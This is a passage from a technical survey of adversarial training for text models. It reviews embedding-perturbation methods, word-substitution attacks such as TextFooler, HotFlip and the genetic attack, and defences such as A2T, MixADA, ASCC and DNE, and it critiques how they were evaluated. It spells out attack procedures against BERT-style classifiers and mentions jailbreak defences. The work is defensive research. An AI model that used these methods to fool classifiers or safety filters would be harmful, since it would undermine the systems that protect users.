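| Adversarial and virtual adversarial | labelled and unlabelled | 6.09% |

On labelled reviews, random noise lowered the error rate by 0.19 percentage points and adversarial training lowered it by 1.18. In a test set of 25,000 reviews, that is about 48 fewer mistakes with random noise and 295 fewer with adversarial training. The direction of the perturbation evidently accounts for most of the gain.

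The noise had so little effect because an average review has about 61,000 embedding coordinates, and in a space with that many dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to any given direction. A random step of length 5 typically moves only about 0.02 along the gradient, while the adversarial step moves the full 5.

The evidence for virtual adversarial training is less clear. It lowered the error rate by 1.48 points, but random noise on the same reviews lowered it by 0.61. Its error rate was also lower than that of ordinary adversarial training (5.91% against 6.21%), but it used 50,000 additional unlabelled reviews, so the comparison isn't fair. DBpedia, a set of Wikipedia texts sorted by category, has no extra unlabelled texts. The error rates there were 0.90% for the baseline, 0.85% for random noise, 0.79% for adversarial training and 0.76% for virtual adversarial training. The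 last two differ by 21 of the 70,000 test texts.

Virtual adversarial training can also increase errors. On Rotten Tomatoes, a set of short film-review snippets, it raised the error rate from 17.9% to 19.1%, while adversarial training lowered it to 16.8% and using both adversarial losses lowered it to 16.6%. There were only 9,596 labelled snippets, averaging 20 words, and each training step used 64 labelled texts for the ordinary loss and 512 texts for the virtual adversarial loss. Miyato and colleagues suspect that the model learned to give stable predictions at the expense of correct ones. This is plausible because a classifier that gives every text the same prediction has a KL penalty of zero.

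*VirAAL* (Senay, Youbi Idrissi and Haziza, 2020) applied virtual adversarial training to intent detection, which means working out what a user of a voice assistant or flight-booking service wants. The largest gains came with less than 30% of the labels. On SNIPS, a set of voice-assistant requests, a model trained this way with 10% of the labels came within 0.4 points of an ordinary model with 50%. However, none of the six training losses compared used random noise, and the ordinary models also had different dropout settings (dropout switches off random parts of a network during training).

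Adversarial training also changed which words had similar embeddings. In the baseline model of Miyato and colleagues, "bad" was the third-nearest word to "good", because language-model pretraining puts words with similar grammatical roles close together. It was sixth after training with random noise, 19th after adversarial training and 21st after virtual adversarial training. The nearest neighbours of "great" moved closer to it. Both changes could plausibly help against synonym swaps, but the researchers did not test this.

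### FreeLB

By 2019, the usual way to build a text classifier was to fine-tune a pretrained transformer such as BERT or RoBERTa, which means training it further on labelled data for one task. In *FreeLB*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) adapted adversarial training to this setting.

Projected gradient descent finds stronger perturbations than a single step, but each step needs a forward and a backward pass through the whole network. The same backward pass can also supply the gradient for the model's parameters at almost no extra cost. The standard method discards this gradient until the search is over, whereas FreeLB uses it at every step:

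1. The program starts with a small random perturbation $\delta_0$.
2. It runs the model on the perturbed embeddings and computes one gradient for the perturbation and another for the parameters.
3. It adds the parameter gradient, divided by the number of steps $K$, to a running total.
4. It moves the perturbation uphill and pulls it back if its length exceeds $\epsilon$.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 $K$ times, it updates the parameters once, using the total.

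The parameters therefore follow the average gradient

$$\frac{1}{K} \sum_{t=0}^{K-1} \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta_t, y),$$

as if the batch were $K$ times larger and contained $K$ perturbed versions of each text. The name is short for "Free Large-Batch". "Free" refers only to the reused gradients. On GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks, FreeLB took two or three steps per update and so needed two or three forward-backward passes instead of one. Zhu and colleagues themselves call the overhead significant.

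The first perturbation in FreeLB's average, $\delta_0$, is random. With $K = 2$, the setting for five of the nine GLUE tasks, half of each update comes from random noise. The experiments compared FreeLB with ordinary fine-tuning and other adversarial methods, but not with a random-noise control, which would have been especially useful here.

If dropout switches off different parts of the network at each step, each update to the perturbation is computed to increase the loss of a different network. Zhu and colleagues therefore kept the same parts switched off throughout the $K$ steps. On RTE, a small GLUE task about whether one sentence follows from another, RoBERTa-large had a median accuracy over five runs of 85.6% with ordinary fine-tuning. FreeLB raised this to 87.1% without the fixed dropout pattern and 88.1% with it.

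### SMART

Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, combined a smoothness penalty with a limit on each update. In simplified form, they minimised

$$L(\theta) + \lambda \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} D\big(f_\theta(x+\delta), f_\theta(x)\big) + \mu\, D\big(f_\theta(x), f_{\tilde\theta}(x)\big),$$

where $f_\theta(x)$ is the model's prediction and $D$ is the KL divergence added up in both directions. The first penalty is close to the one in virtual adversarial training. The second compares the current model with $\tilde\theta$, a moving average of its earlier versions, and penalises changes in its predictions on unaltered text. Its purpose is to stop fine-tuning from quickly overwriting what the model learned in pretraining.

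SMART searched for each perturbation with a single gradient step. It ran the model on perturbed text twice, once to find the perturbation and once to train on it, and also needed a prediction from the averaged model. By a rough count, this triples the computation for each update. Neither SMART nor FreeLB slows the finished classifier.

### Gains on GLUE

*Adversarial Regularization as Stackelberg Game* (Zuo, Liang and colleagues, 2021) introduced a new variant and compared several methods on BERT-base. The table gives scores on GLUE's development data. The score is a correlation for CoLA, which tests whether a sentence is grammatical, and accuracy for the other individual tasks.

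| Task | Training examples | Ordinary fine-tuning | FreeLB | SMART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 2,500 | 63.5 | 70.0 | 71.2 |
| MRPC (are two sentences paraphrases?) | 3,700 | 84.1 | 86.0 | 87.7 |
| CoLA | 8,500 | 54.7 | 58.9 | 59.1 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 67,000 | 92.9 | 93.4 | 93.0 |
| QNLI (does a text answer a question?) | 108,000 | 91.1 | 91.5 | 91.7 |
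| MNLI (like RTE, with more varied texts) | 393,000 | 84.5 | 85.4 | 85.6 |
| Average of eight tasks | | 81.5 | 83.3 | 83.8 |

The SMART scores come from Jiang and colleagues' own paper, and all six of its authors also worked on the 2021 comparison, so this is not an independent check.

The gains were largest on the three tasks with fewer than 10,000 training examples and at most about one point on the others, which fits a method that mainly prevents overfitting. Jiang and colleagues also tested the two parts of SMART separately. On RTE, the smoothness penalty alone reached 71.2% and the update limit alone reached 70.8%, so the update limit achieved almost the entire 7.7-point gain without any perturbation. On MNLI, the perturbation mattered more, because the smoothness penalty alone added 0.9 points and the update limit alone added 0.3.

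Development scores can overstate a method's benefit if researchers also use them to choose its settings, and Zhu and colleagues set the perturbation size, step size and number of steps separately for each task. Results on GLUE's hidden test data were more modest. FreeLB raised BERT-base's overall score from 78.3 to 79.4, although accuracy on MRPC fell from 84.8% to 83.5%. For RoBERTa-large, an ensemble of seven models per task scored 88.8, compared with 88.5 for the existing RoBERTa ensemble. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice question set, FreeLB beat the researchers' own RoBERTa baseline by 1.25 points on development data, but its test accuracy of 72.2% was only 0.1 points above RoBERTa's published result.

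Stronger pretrained models also benefited less. On RTE, FreeLB added 6.5 points to BERT-base, 1.5 to RoBERTa-large and 0.7 to ALBERT-xxlarge, a later model with a higher starting score. This is partly because better models make fewer mistakes to correct, but the share of mistakes removed also fell, from 18% to 11% to 6%.

### Does smoothness explain the gains?

Zhu and colleagues ran one kind of attack, which perturbed the embeddings directly. For texts that all the compared models classified correctly, they used 2,000 gradient steps to search for the perturbation that raised the loss most. The table gives the median increase in loss, multiplied by 10,000, followed by the model's development score on clean text.

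| Task | Ordinary fine-tuning | Projected gradient descent | FreeLB |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 5.1 (86.69) | 4.7 (87.41) | 3.0 (89.21) |
| CoLA | 6.1 (69.91) | 128.2 (70.84) | 1.4 (71.40) |
| MRPC | 102 (91.67) | 57 (91.17) | 36 (91.17) |

FreeLB made the loss flatter on all three tasks, so it made the models more robust to small vector perturbations. Zhu and colleagues consider the clean scores consistent with this, but only the RTE results clearly fit. On CoLA, the median increase in loss under perturbation was about 20 times larger after training with projected gradient descent than after ordinary fine-tuning, yet the clean score rose. On MRPC, both adversarial methods made the loss flatter but slightly reduced accuracy.

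*Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse* (2020) offers another explanation, which is that ordinary fine-tuning damages the general-purpose representations a model learned in pretraining, and that preserving them improves accuracy. Its two methods, R3F and R4F, reportedly outperformed FreeLB and SMART with less computation. SMART's update limit produced a strong result on RTE, which fits this explanation because the limit keeps the model close to its earlier predictions and doesn't alter the input.

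### Vectors that correspond to no word

A vocabulary of 50,000 words occupies only 50,000 points in a space with hundreds of dimensions, so a perturbed embedding almost never matches the embedding of a real word. This doesn't matter if the aim is regularisation, because the perturbation only has to improve the model's performance on real text, which researchers can measure with clean test data.

Perturbing embeddings has a practical advantage over replacing words. Zhu and colleagues point out that replacing a word may change the correct label, and that people are needed to check whether it has. A researcher can more safely assume that the label still applies after a very small change to the embeddings, although nobody can check this by reading the result.

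An attacker who perturbs embeddings is strictly stronger than one who alters text only if the permitted perturbations include the word swaps. Zhu and colleagues also claim that their embedding attacker is "strictly stronger" because it can make changes that no text could produce. But their limit on GLUE was between 0.01 and 0.6 for the entire text, depending on the task, which excludes any swap that moves an embedding further. Jiang and colleagues report a limit of 0.00001 per coordinate. For BERT-base, with 768 coordinates per embedding, this lets a word move by less than 0.0003, far too little to reach a synonym.

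Zuo and colleagues state that they care about accuracy on clean data and that robustness is a different property. The SMART experiments came closest to testing robustness with Adversarial NLI, a set of sentence pairs that people wrote to fool earlier models. With the same combined training data, SMART raised RoBERTa-large's test accuracy from 53.7% to 57.1%. Accuracy fell from 73.8% to 72.4% on the first of the three rounds of examples but rose from 44.4% to 50.3% on the third. The sentence pairs were fixed in advance, so the test did not search for weaknesses specific to the SMART model. Li and colleagues later measured accuracy under word-swap attacks for FreeLB++, a modified version of FreeLB.

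### Embedding perturbation since 2025

The GLUE results come from encoders with at most 356 million parameters and may not carry over to today's large language models. Even on older encoders, the method can be unstable. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) trained BERT and RoBERTa to detect toxic text using a gradient perturbation with $\epsilon = 1$. Training was stable on the ToxiGen dataset but collapsed on Jigsaw. The paper attributes this to differences in how the models process the two datasets. The size of the perturbation may also have contributed. If both groups measured length the same way, it exceeds every limit Zhu and colleagues chose for GLUE.

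*Small Data, Big Noise* (2026) applies adversarial training to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common method of fine-tuning large models that trains small additions to the weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Other recent work perturbs the embeddings of large language models to defend against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The main advantage is that this takes less computation, as *FedEAT* (2025) notes, because a search over real text has to try tokens from the whole vocabulary. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) uses projected gradient descent on harmful prompts to train chat models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and allows each token's embedding to move by up to 0.05.

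*STShield* (2025) is closer to classification. It trains a language model to end its output with a token that marks the exchange as safe or unsafe, and it perturbs the embeddings to defeat both this detector and the model's safety training. It still aims to resist attacks, so it does not test whether the gains on GLUE would also appear in a large model.

*Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) perturbs sentence representations instead of word embeddings. A fixed encoder produces the representations, and a small classifier trains on perturbed versions of them, which are recomputed as the classifier changes. The study also trains on malicious sentences that a language model paraphrased in advance. Unlike the perturbed representations, these paraphrases are real texts that an attacker could send, but they do not adapt to the classifier during training.

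## Classifier experiments that replace words or characters

Attackers can only change a text's words and characters, so training the classifier on texts altered in this way is a more direct defence than training it on shifted embeddings. A program has to search for each altered text, which takes much longer than computing a gradient step. The experiments differ mainly in how many altered texts the program finds and whether it repeats the search as the model changes.

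### Searching for a word substitution

Most word-substitution attacks follow a procedure like TextFooler's:

1. Rank the words of the text by their influence on the prediction.
2. For the most influential word, collect candidate substitutes from a thesaurus or from nearby word vectors.
3. Reject candidates that fail tests of grammar and similarity.
4. Run the classifier on the texts that remain. If one of them changes the label, stop. Otherwise keep the substitute that lowers confidence in the correct label most, and move to the next word.

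Jin and colleagues considered up to 50 substitutes per word and skipped common words such as "the" and "when". The ranking mattered most. BERT's accuracy under attack on Rotten Tomatoes snippets was 11.5% with the ranking and 68.3% when they changed the same share of words at random positions. Removing the sentence-similarity test lowered accuracy from 11.5% to 6.2%, but the attack then made substitutions such as "diction" for "expressive".

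*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) introduced the genetic attack. The attack keeps 60 altered versions of a text, combines pairs of the more successful ones word by word, and replaces one more word in each result. It changed an LSTM's prediction on 97% of the IMDB reviews the model had classified correctly. Twenty volunteers who read altered reviews gave the original label in 92.3% of their answers.

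### HotFlip's gradient estimate

Step 4 needs one run of the classifier per candidate. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, replaced most of these runs with a single gradient computation. If $e_a$ is the embedding of the current word or character, $e_b$ that of a substitute and $g$ the gradient of the loss at $e_a$, then

$$L(b) - L(a) \approx g \cdot (e_b - e_a).$$

One backward pass gives $g$ for every position in the text, so the program can estimate the effect of every possible swap at once.

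The two-dimensional classifier from the theory section shows how this works. The text has embedding $(1, -0.5)$ and a loss of 0.313, and the gradient is $(-0.807, -1.076)$. Suppose there are three possible substitutes:

| Substitute's embedding | Estimated change in loss | True change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| (0.4, −1.3) | 1.345 | 3.705 |
| (0.6, −0.4) | 0.215 | 0.285 |
| (0.9, −0.2) | −0.242 | −0.174 |

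The estimates are inaccurate, especially for the most distant substitute, but they rank the substitutes correctly, and the attack uses only the ranking. The ranking is always correct for this classifier because its score is linear. In a deep network, the effect of a distant substitute can be quite different from the gradient estimate.

Ebrahimi and colleagues mainly attacked a character-level classifier for AG News texts. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in a story about Soweto changed the prediction from world news (57% confidence) to science and technology (95% confidence). The attack changed about 4% of a text's characters on average.

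The model then trained on altered texts, with new ones generated for every batch. To save time, the training program made all of a text's changes after one backward pass. The attack used for testing was stronger because it recomputed the gradient after each change and kept several partly altered versions of the text as it searched.

| Training | Error on clean text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
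| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| Random character changes | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| Perturbed embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| HotFlip changes | 7.65% | 69.32% |

HotFlip training reduced both the error on clean text and the success rate of attacks. On clean text, the model classified about 47 more of the 7,600 test texts correctly. Training on random character changes slightly increased the error on clean text. Perturbing embeddings during training, with the method of Miyato and colleagues adapted to characters, gave some protection against real character changes, but less than HotFlip training did. Even the best model failed under most attacks, and Ebrahimi and colleagues called its error rate unacceptable.

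HotFlip was much less effective on whole words than on characters. Each replacement word had to have the same part of speech as the original and a closely matching embedding. Under these constraints, one or two swaps changed the model's classification of only 41 sentences, or 2% of the SST sentences it had classified correctly.

### Adding altered texts once

Each successful genetic attack on an IMDB review took 43.5 seconds on average, which was far too slow to repeat for every training batch. Early experiments therefore ran an attack once against a trained model, added the altered texts to the training data and trained a new model on the expanded data.

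Alzantot and colleagues added 1,000 altered reviews to the 25,000 in IMDB's training set. The new model classified nearly all of the added reviews correctly but was no more robust on the test set. Jin and colleagues added every altered training text that had fooled BERT and found a modest improvement. In *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding*, Wang and Wang (2020) used PWWS, an attack that takes substitutes from the WordNet thesaurus, to generate texts for 10% of each dataset. In *Better Robustness by More Coverage*, Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020) ran the same kind of experiment on pretrained models. The table gives accuracy under a new attack on each model.

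| Study | Dataset and model | Attack | Ordinary training | Altered texts added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Rotten Tomatoes, BERT | TextFooler | 11.5 | 18.7 |
| Jin and colleagues | SNLI, BERT | TextFooler | 4.0 | 8.3 |
| Wang and Wang | IMDB, LSTM | PWWS | 26.3 | 29.3 |
| Wang and Wang | IMDB, CNN | PWWS | 13.5 | 10.5 |
| Wang and Wang | AG News, LSTM | PWWS | 63.0 | 72.8 |
| Si and colleagues | IMDB, RoBERTa | PWWS | 28.1 | 24.8 |
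| Si and colleagues | IMDB, RoBERTa | TextFooler | 6.4 | 12.5 |
| Si and colleagues | AG News, RoBERTa | PWWS | 47.5 | 67.0 |
| Si and colleagues | AG News, RoBERTa | TextFooler | 25.5 | 44.6 |

The method clearly helped on AG News but did little on IMDB, where some models became worse. Text length may partly explain this. AG News texts average 43 words and IMDB reviews more than 200, so a few thousand altered reviews cover a much smaller share of what an attacker could write. The IMDB differences could also be partly due to chance, because they are small and the test samples were limited. Wang and Wang attacked 1,000 texts per dataset, and Si and colleagues attacked only 488 IMDB reviews.

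### Why the added texts go stale

An altered text exploits a weakness specific to one set of parameters. Si and colleagues showed this by fine-tuning BERT on IMDB, attacking it with TextFooler and storing the altered reviews. The model classified 3.5% of them correctly. They then fine-tuned BERT again on the same data with a different random seed and no defence. The second model classified 76.6% of the stored reviews correctly, but a new TextFooler attack reduced its accuracy to 1.6%.

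The same thing happens during adversarial training. Once the model's parameters change, many of the stored texts no longer fool it, and it can memorise the rest, as it did in Alzantot and colleagues' experiment. It then learns little more from them, though a new search would find other texts that fool it. The result also means that accuracy on a stored set of altered texts is weak evidence of robustness. Si and colleagues found that several earlier papers had evaluated defences this way, and had to email some researchers to find out which kind of test they had run.

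Regenerating the texts can also give worse results. When Si and colleagues regenerated them at every epoch (one pass through the training data), RoBERTa's accuracy on SST-2 under PWWS was 28.8%, compared with 41.9% when they generated them once from a fully trained model. Both models also used the interpolation method described below. The researchers suspect that attacks on a barely trained model in the first epochs produce texts that are too easy.

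Wang and Wang replaced randomly selected words in the training texts with random synonyms, without any search, and made new replacements every epoch. They also made random replacements in each text given to the trained classifier. An LSTM trained this way kept 82.2% accuracy under PWWS on IMDB, while its clean accuracy fell from 88.8% to 87.0%. Training probably doesn't explain all of this robustness, because random replacement at test time can overwrite the attacker's chosen words and makes the classifier's answers to the attacker's queries less consistent. Jia and colleagues' CNN gained much less protection from random alterations made only during training, but it was tested against the genetic attack rather than PWWS.

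### A2T

Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, made the search cheap enough to repeat several times during training. They called the method A2T, for "Attacking to Training". Its objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[L(\theta,x,y) + \alpha\, L(\theta, A(\theta,x,y), y)\big],$$

where $A(\theta,x,y)$ is the altered text that the attack finds against the current model. They set $\alpha = 1$, so a clean text and an altered one count equally, and did not try other values.

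The model first trains for one epoch on clean data, so that the program never attacks an untrained model, and then for three adversarial epochs. Before each adversarial epoch, the program shuffles the training data and attacks one text after another until the number of successful alterations reaches 20% of the dataset or no texts remain. The model then trains on the original and altered texts together. Yoo and Qi chose 20% after early trials. In a later test on IMDB, larger shares didn't make the model more robust.

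#### The cheaper attack

TextFooler's deletion test takes one run of the model per word. A2T scores word $i$ by the gradient of the loss with respect to its embedding $e_i$:

$$I(x_i) = \lVert \nabla_{e_i} L(\theta, x, y) \rVert_1.$$

The vertical bars with subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's coordinates. One forward and one backward pass are therefore enough to rank every part of the text.

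For each word, A2T then tries the 20 nearest neighbours in a set of word vectors that other researchers had adjusted to bring synonyms together. It computes these neighbours once, in advance. A substitute must have the same part of speech as the original word and a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.8, where 1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction. The altered text as a whole must have a similarity of at least 0.9 to the original. A2T measures this with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. TextFooler uses the Universal Sentence Encoder, which can take up 9 GB of graphics memory, about ten times as much as DistilBERT. A2T may change at most 10% of the words and, during training, stops after 200 queries per text.

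Attacking 1,000 IMDB reviews took 17,268 seconds with TextFooler, 8,760 with TextFooler and gradient ranking, and 5,988 with A2T. Gradient ranking accounted for most of the time saved. A2T is still slow. At six seconds per review, attacking 4,000 reviews for one IMDB epoch would take 6.7 hours on the same hardware. Failed attacks would add to that, though the query limit should save some time. In 2025, *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* still described adversarial training with even the fast white-box attacks as significantly slower than ordinary training.

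#### Results on clean text, under attack and on other domains

Yoo and Qi trained BERT and RoBERTa on IMDB, Rotten Tomatoes, 30,000 Yelp reviews and SNLI. The table shows BERT's results, with ordinary training before each arrow and A2T after it. "Other domain" means a dataset the model had not trained on, which was Yelp for the two film-review models, IMDB for the Yelp model and MNLI for the SNLI model. The last three columns give attack success rates in percent, so lower is better.

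| Training data | Clean accuracy | Other domain | A2T attack | TextFooler | PSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 93.97 → 94.49 | 92.13 → 92.50 | 42.9 → 12.7 | 85.0 → 66.0 | 43.8 → 16.5 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 85.40 → 85.61 | 90.60 → 88.45 | 20.9 → 13.2 | 91.6 → 90.6 | 81.6 → 73.2 |
| Yelp | 96.34 → 96.68 | 88.31 → 89.24 | 25.4 → 11.5 | 55.9 → 57.9 | 40.3 → 26.4 |
| SNLI | 90.29 → 90.16 | 73.34 → 73.79 | 53.3 → 15.6 | 97.5 → 92.2 | 92.1 → 89.1 |

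Clean accuracy rose on the three review datasets and fell slightly on SNLI, and RoBERTa showed the same pattern, with all changes about half a point or less. Yoo and Qi trained each model three times, but their tables don't show how much the runs varied, so some of the gains may be noise. Accuracy on the other domain improved slightly in six of eight cases, but BERT trained on Rotten Tomatoes lost more than two points. The safest conclusion is that A2T does not noticeably reduce clean accuracy.

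A2T training gave strong protection against its own attack on every dataset. Protection against other attacks was good on IMDB but weak on the short texts of Rotten Tomatoes and SNLI, where TextFooler still succeeded more than 90% of the time. On IMDB, the training even reduced the success rate of PSO, which takes its substitutes from HowNet, a dictionary that A2T does not use. The success rate of PWWS, which uses WordNet, also fell on IMDB, from 87.5% to 70.9%.

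Testing on stored adversarial texts made A2T look much more robust than it was. On IMDB, the A2T-trained BERT correctly classified 94.0% of the TextFooler reviews that had fooled ordinary BERT, but a new TextFooler attack on the A2T-trained model succeeded 66.0% of the time.

Yoo and Qi also trained models on back-translations, which are texts translated into German and back to English without any attempt to fool the model. On IMDB, this lowered the success rate of the A2T attack on BERT from 42.9% to 33.1%. Ordinary variation in wording therefore produced about a third of the improvement that A2T training did. On SNLI, back-translation produced an improvement of only 5 points, compared with 37.7 for A2T training.

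#### Substitutes from a language model

A variant called A2T-MLM finds substitutes by hiding a word and using BERT to predict which words would fit the gap. The resulting sentences are usually fluent, but a word that fits may have a different meaning. For example, both "good" and "bad" fit in "a ___ film". If a substitution like this changes the meaning but the sentence keeps its old label, the classifier trains on a wrong label.

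This probably explains why A2T-MLM reduced clean accuracy on all four datasets with both models. On SNLI, BERT's clean accuracy fell from 90.3% to 87.9%. A2T-MLM also gave uneven protection against other attacks. It helped BERT on every dataset against BAE, an earlier attack that also takes substitutes from a language model. On SNLI, BAE's success rate fell from 76.7% to 60.9%. But TextFooler's success rate against BERT on Yelp rose from 55.9% to 67.7%. RoBERTa gained more, and on IMDB TextFooler's success rate against it fell from 95.2% to 72.9%.

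### MixADA

Si and colleagues tried to cover more of the attack space by interpolating between examples, without searching for more texts. Their method, which they call both MixADA and AMDA, first adds altered texts to the training data once. It then takes random pairs from the combined data and mixes their internal representations and labels:

$$\hat{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \hat{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j.$$

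If $\lambda = 0.7$, $x_i$ is positive and $x_j$ is negative, the model must learn to predict "70% positive" for the mixture. The program draws $\lambda$ at random for each pair. It mixes either one vector for each whole text or the vectors of all its tokens, taken from the network's seventh, ninth or twelfth layer.

RoBERTa's accuracy on IMDB under TextFooler was 6.4% with ordinary training, 12.5% with added altered texts and about 22% with mixing alone. Combining the two methods raised it to 51.8% when mixing token vectors and 49.2% when mixing text vectors, while clean accuracy changed by less than half a point. BERT benefited less, reaching 17.4% at best. A mixture of two unrelated reviews is unlikely to resemble an attack, so the benefit may come from smoother predictions between examples.

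MixADA needs no synonym list of its own, but the researchers generated its training texts with the same attack they later used for testing. The results therefore apply to a defender who has the attacker's program, including its synonym list, and they don't show whether the protection extends to a different attack.

### Training on mixtures of synonyms

Another approach mixes the embeddings of a single word's synonyms. For a word with permitted substitutes $u_1, \dots, u_T$, counting the word itself, the program trains on points

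$$\hat{v} = \sum_{j=1}^{T} w_j\, v(u_j), \qquad w_j \ge 0, \quad \sum_{j} w_j = 1.$$

These points form the convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains all the synonyms. In the earlier example with "good" at $(2,1)$, "nice" at $(3,2)$ and "fine" at $(1,2)$, the hull is a triangle with half the area of the box used for interval bounds. Because the weights $w_j$ can change continuously, a program can use gradients to search for the worst mixture and can change all words of a text at once.

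#### ASCC

Most mixtures do not correspond to a real word, so training on them may defend against texts that nobody can write. *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (Dong, Ji and colleagues, 2021) addresses this with Adversarial Sparse Convex Combination (ASCC), which adds a penalty on the entropy of the weights, $-\sum_j w_j \log w_j$. The entropy is zero when one word has all the weight, and about 1.04 for weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, so the attack has to raise the loss while keeping each mixture close to one real substitute. The attack takes ten gradient steps, and the model then trains on the clean loss plus four times the KL divergence between its predictions for the clean text and for the mixtures.

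Without the entropy penalty, a CNN on IMDB had 61.6% accuracy under PWWS, compared with 75.7% at the chosen setting. An LSTM trained with ASCC had 79.0% accuracy under the genetic attack and 77.1% under PWWS, while one trained inside an L2 ball, the region Miyato and colleagues used, had 20.1% and 11.7%. ASCC lowered the LSTM's accuracy on clean text from 88.5% to 82.5%. It lowered BERT's clean accuracy more, from 92.2% to 77.5%, but raised its accuracy under the genetic attack from 16.4% to 70.2%.

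Much of the protection came from the word vectors. Dong and colleagues froze the vectors that ASCC had trained and trained a new LSTM on top of them in the ordinary way. This LSTM had 73.4% accuracy under the genetic attack, compared with 7.9% for an LSTM with standard vectors. ASCC can reshape the vectors because each mixture depends on all of a word's synonyms, so every update can move all their vectors together.

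#### DNE

In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2020) had already made a similar argument about the vectors. If each training text contains one chosen substitute, only that substitute's embedding moves, and the distances between synonyms change in ways the model has not been trained to handle. Their method, DNE, starts from random mixtures of synonym embeddings, with weights drawn from a Dirichlet distribution. The distribution's settings determine whether a typical mixture lies near a single word or near the average of all of them. A few gradient steps then move the mixture to a point in the hull where the model's loss is higher, and the model trains on every point along the way.

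DNE also draws random mixtures when it classifies a text, and takes a weighted average of the predictions. If an attacker replaces "good" with "nice", the program will mix the synonyms of "nice", some of which may not be synonyms of "good". During training, the mixtures for each word therefore include synonyms of its synonyms, at less than half the expected weight. Zhou and colleagues accept a small loss of clean accuracy for this. Including more distant synonyms would be risky, since chains of synonyms eventually connect "good" to "bad".

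ASCC and DNE both take their substitutes from the list used by the genetic attack, which gives each word its eight nearest neighbours in an adjusted set of word vectors. Dong and colleagues used the same list for both of their test attacks and left the choice of list to future work. Their accuracy of 79.0% was therefore measured against attacks whose substitutes the defender already knew. An attacker with another thesaurus could choose a word outside the hull, where the model has had no adversarial training.

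## How doubly adversarial training of a translation model works

Doubly adversarial training, the 2019 method of Cheng and colleagues, alters two texts per training example, whereas adversarial training of a classifier alters one and keeps its label. For each sentence pair, its AdvGen algorithm replaces some words of the source sentence and then some words of the decoder input, the shifted reference translation that the decoder reads during training. The model is still trained to predict the original reference.

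Cheng and colleagues applied the method to the Transformer, then the standard design for translation models, using 1.2 million Chinese-English and 4.5 million English-German sentence pairs. Their models split text into sub-word units, so some of the "words" that AdvGen replaces are fragments of words.

### Altering the source sentence

Let $x$ be the source sentence and $y$ the reference. In principle, the attack looks for the sentence $x'$ that solves

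$$\max_{x'} \; -\log P(y \mid x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad R(x', x) \le \epsilon,$$

where $R$ measures how far $x'$ has moved from $x$ in meaning. There are far too many possible sentences to search, so AdvGen uses a shortcut:

1. It picks a fraction $\gamma$ of the positions in the sentence, with every position equally likely. In most experiments $\gamma$ was 0.25, or five words of a 20-word sentence.
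2. For each of these positions, a language model ranks the vocabulary by how well each word fits there. It reads the words on both sides, but not the word itself. AdvGen keeps the ten likeliest words and drops the original if it is among them.
3. It computes the gradient of the translation loss with respect to the original word's embedding.
4. It subtracts the original word's embedding from each candidate's to get a shift, and chooses the candidate whose shift has the highest cosine with the gradient.

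In symbols, with $e(w)$ for the embedding of word $w$ and $V_i$ for the candidates at position $i$,

$$x_i' = \arg\max_{w \in V_i} \cos\big(e(w) - e(x_i),\, g_i\big), \qquad g_i = \nabla_{e(x_i)} \big[-\log P(y \mid x)\big].$$

The cosine runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction.

Suppose the original word has the embedding $(1, 0)$ and the gradient is $(0.6, 0.8)$. The last column of the table gives the dot product of the shift and the gradient, which is the first-order estimate of how much the loss will rise.

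| Candidate | Shift | Cosine | Estimated rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.99 | 0.7 |
| (2, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| (0.2, 0.6) | (−0.8, 0.6) | 0 | 0 |

AdvGen chooses the first candidate. HotFlip, which ranks substitutes by the dot product, would make the same choice here, but the two rules can disagree because the cosine does not depend on the size of the shift. If the second candidate were at $(3, 0)$, HotFlip would choose it because its estimated rise in loss would be 1.2, but AdvGen would still choose the first because the second's cosine would still be 0.6. AdvGen would choose a candidate at $(1.06, 0.08)$ over all of these because its cosine is 1, although its estimated rise in loss is only 0.1.

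Cheng and colleagues do not compare the two rules. One argument for the cosine is that the dot product tends to favour distant words, for which the first-order estimate is least reliable. Michel and colleagues use the dot product to attack translation models, but one version of their attack limits substitutes to each word's ten nearest neighbours to address this problem. The cosine, however, can select a substitute that hardly affects the model.

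AdvGen also has no minimum cosine, so it replaces the word at every selected position, even if none of the ten candidates would raise the loss. The embeddings of the smaller Transformer have 512 coordinates, and if the ten shifts pointed in random directions, their best cosine with the gradient would average only about 0.07. Real embeddings are not random, but many of AdvGen's substitutes are probably much less damaging than the worst word in the vocabulary would be.

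AdvGen chooses all the substitutes in parallel, using the original sentence for both the gradients and the language model. This saves time because one backward pass covers every position, but a substitute that fits the original words around it may not fit the other substitutes. In "She played the piano", for example, "tuned" could plausibly replace "played" and "game" could plausibly replace "piano", but together they give "She tuned the game". Such combinations may be one reason why Cheng, Jiang and colleagues call the 2019 method's altered sentences "unnatural" in a follow-up paper, *AdvAug* (2020).

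### The language model's job

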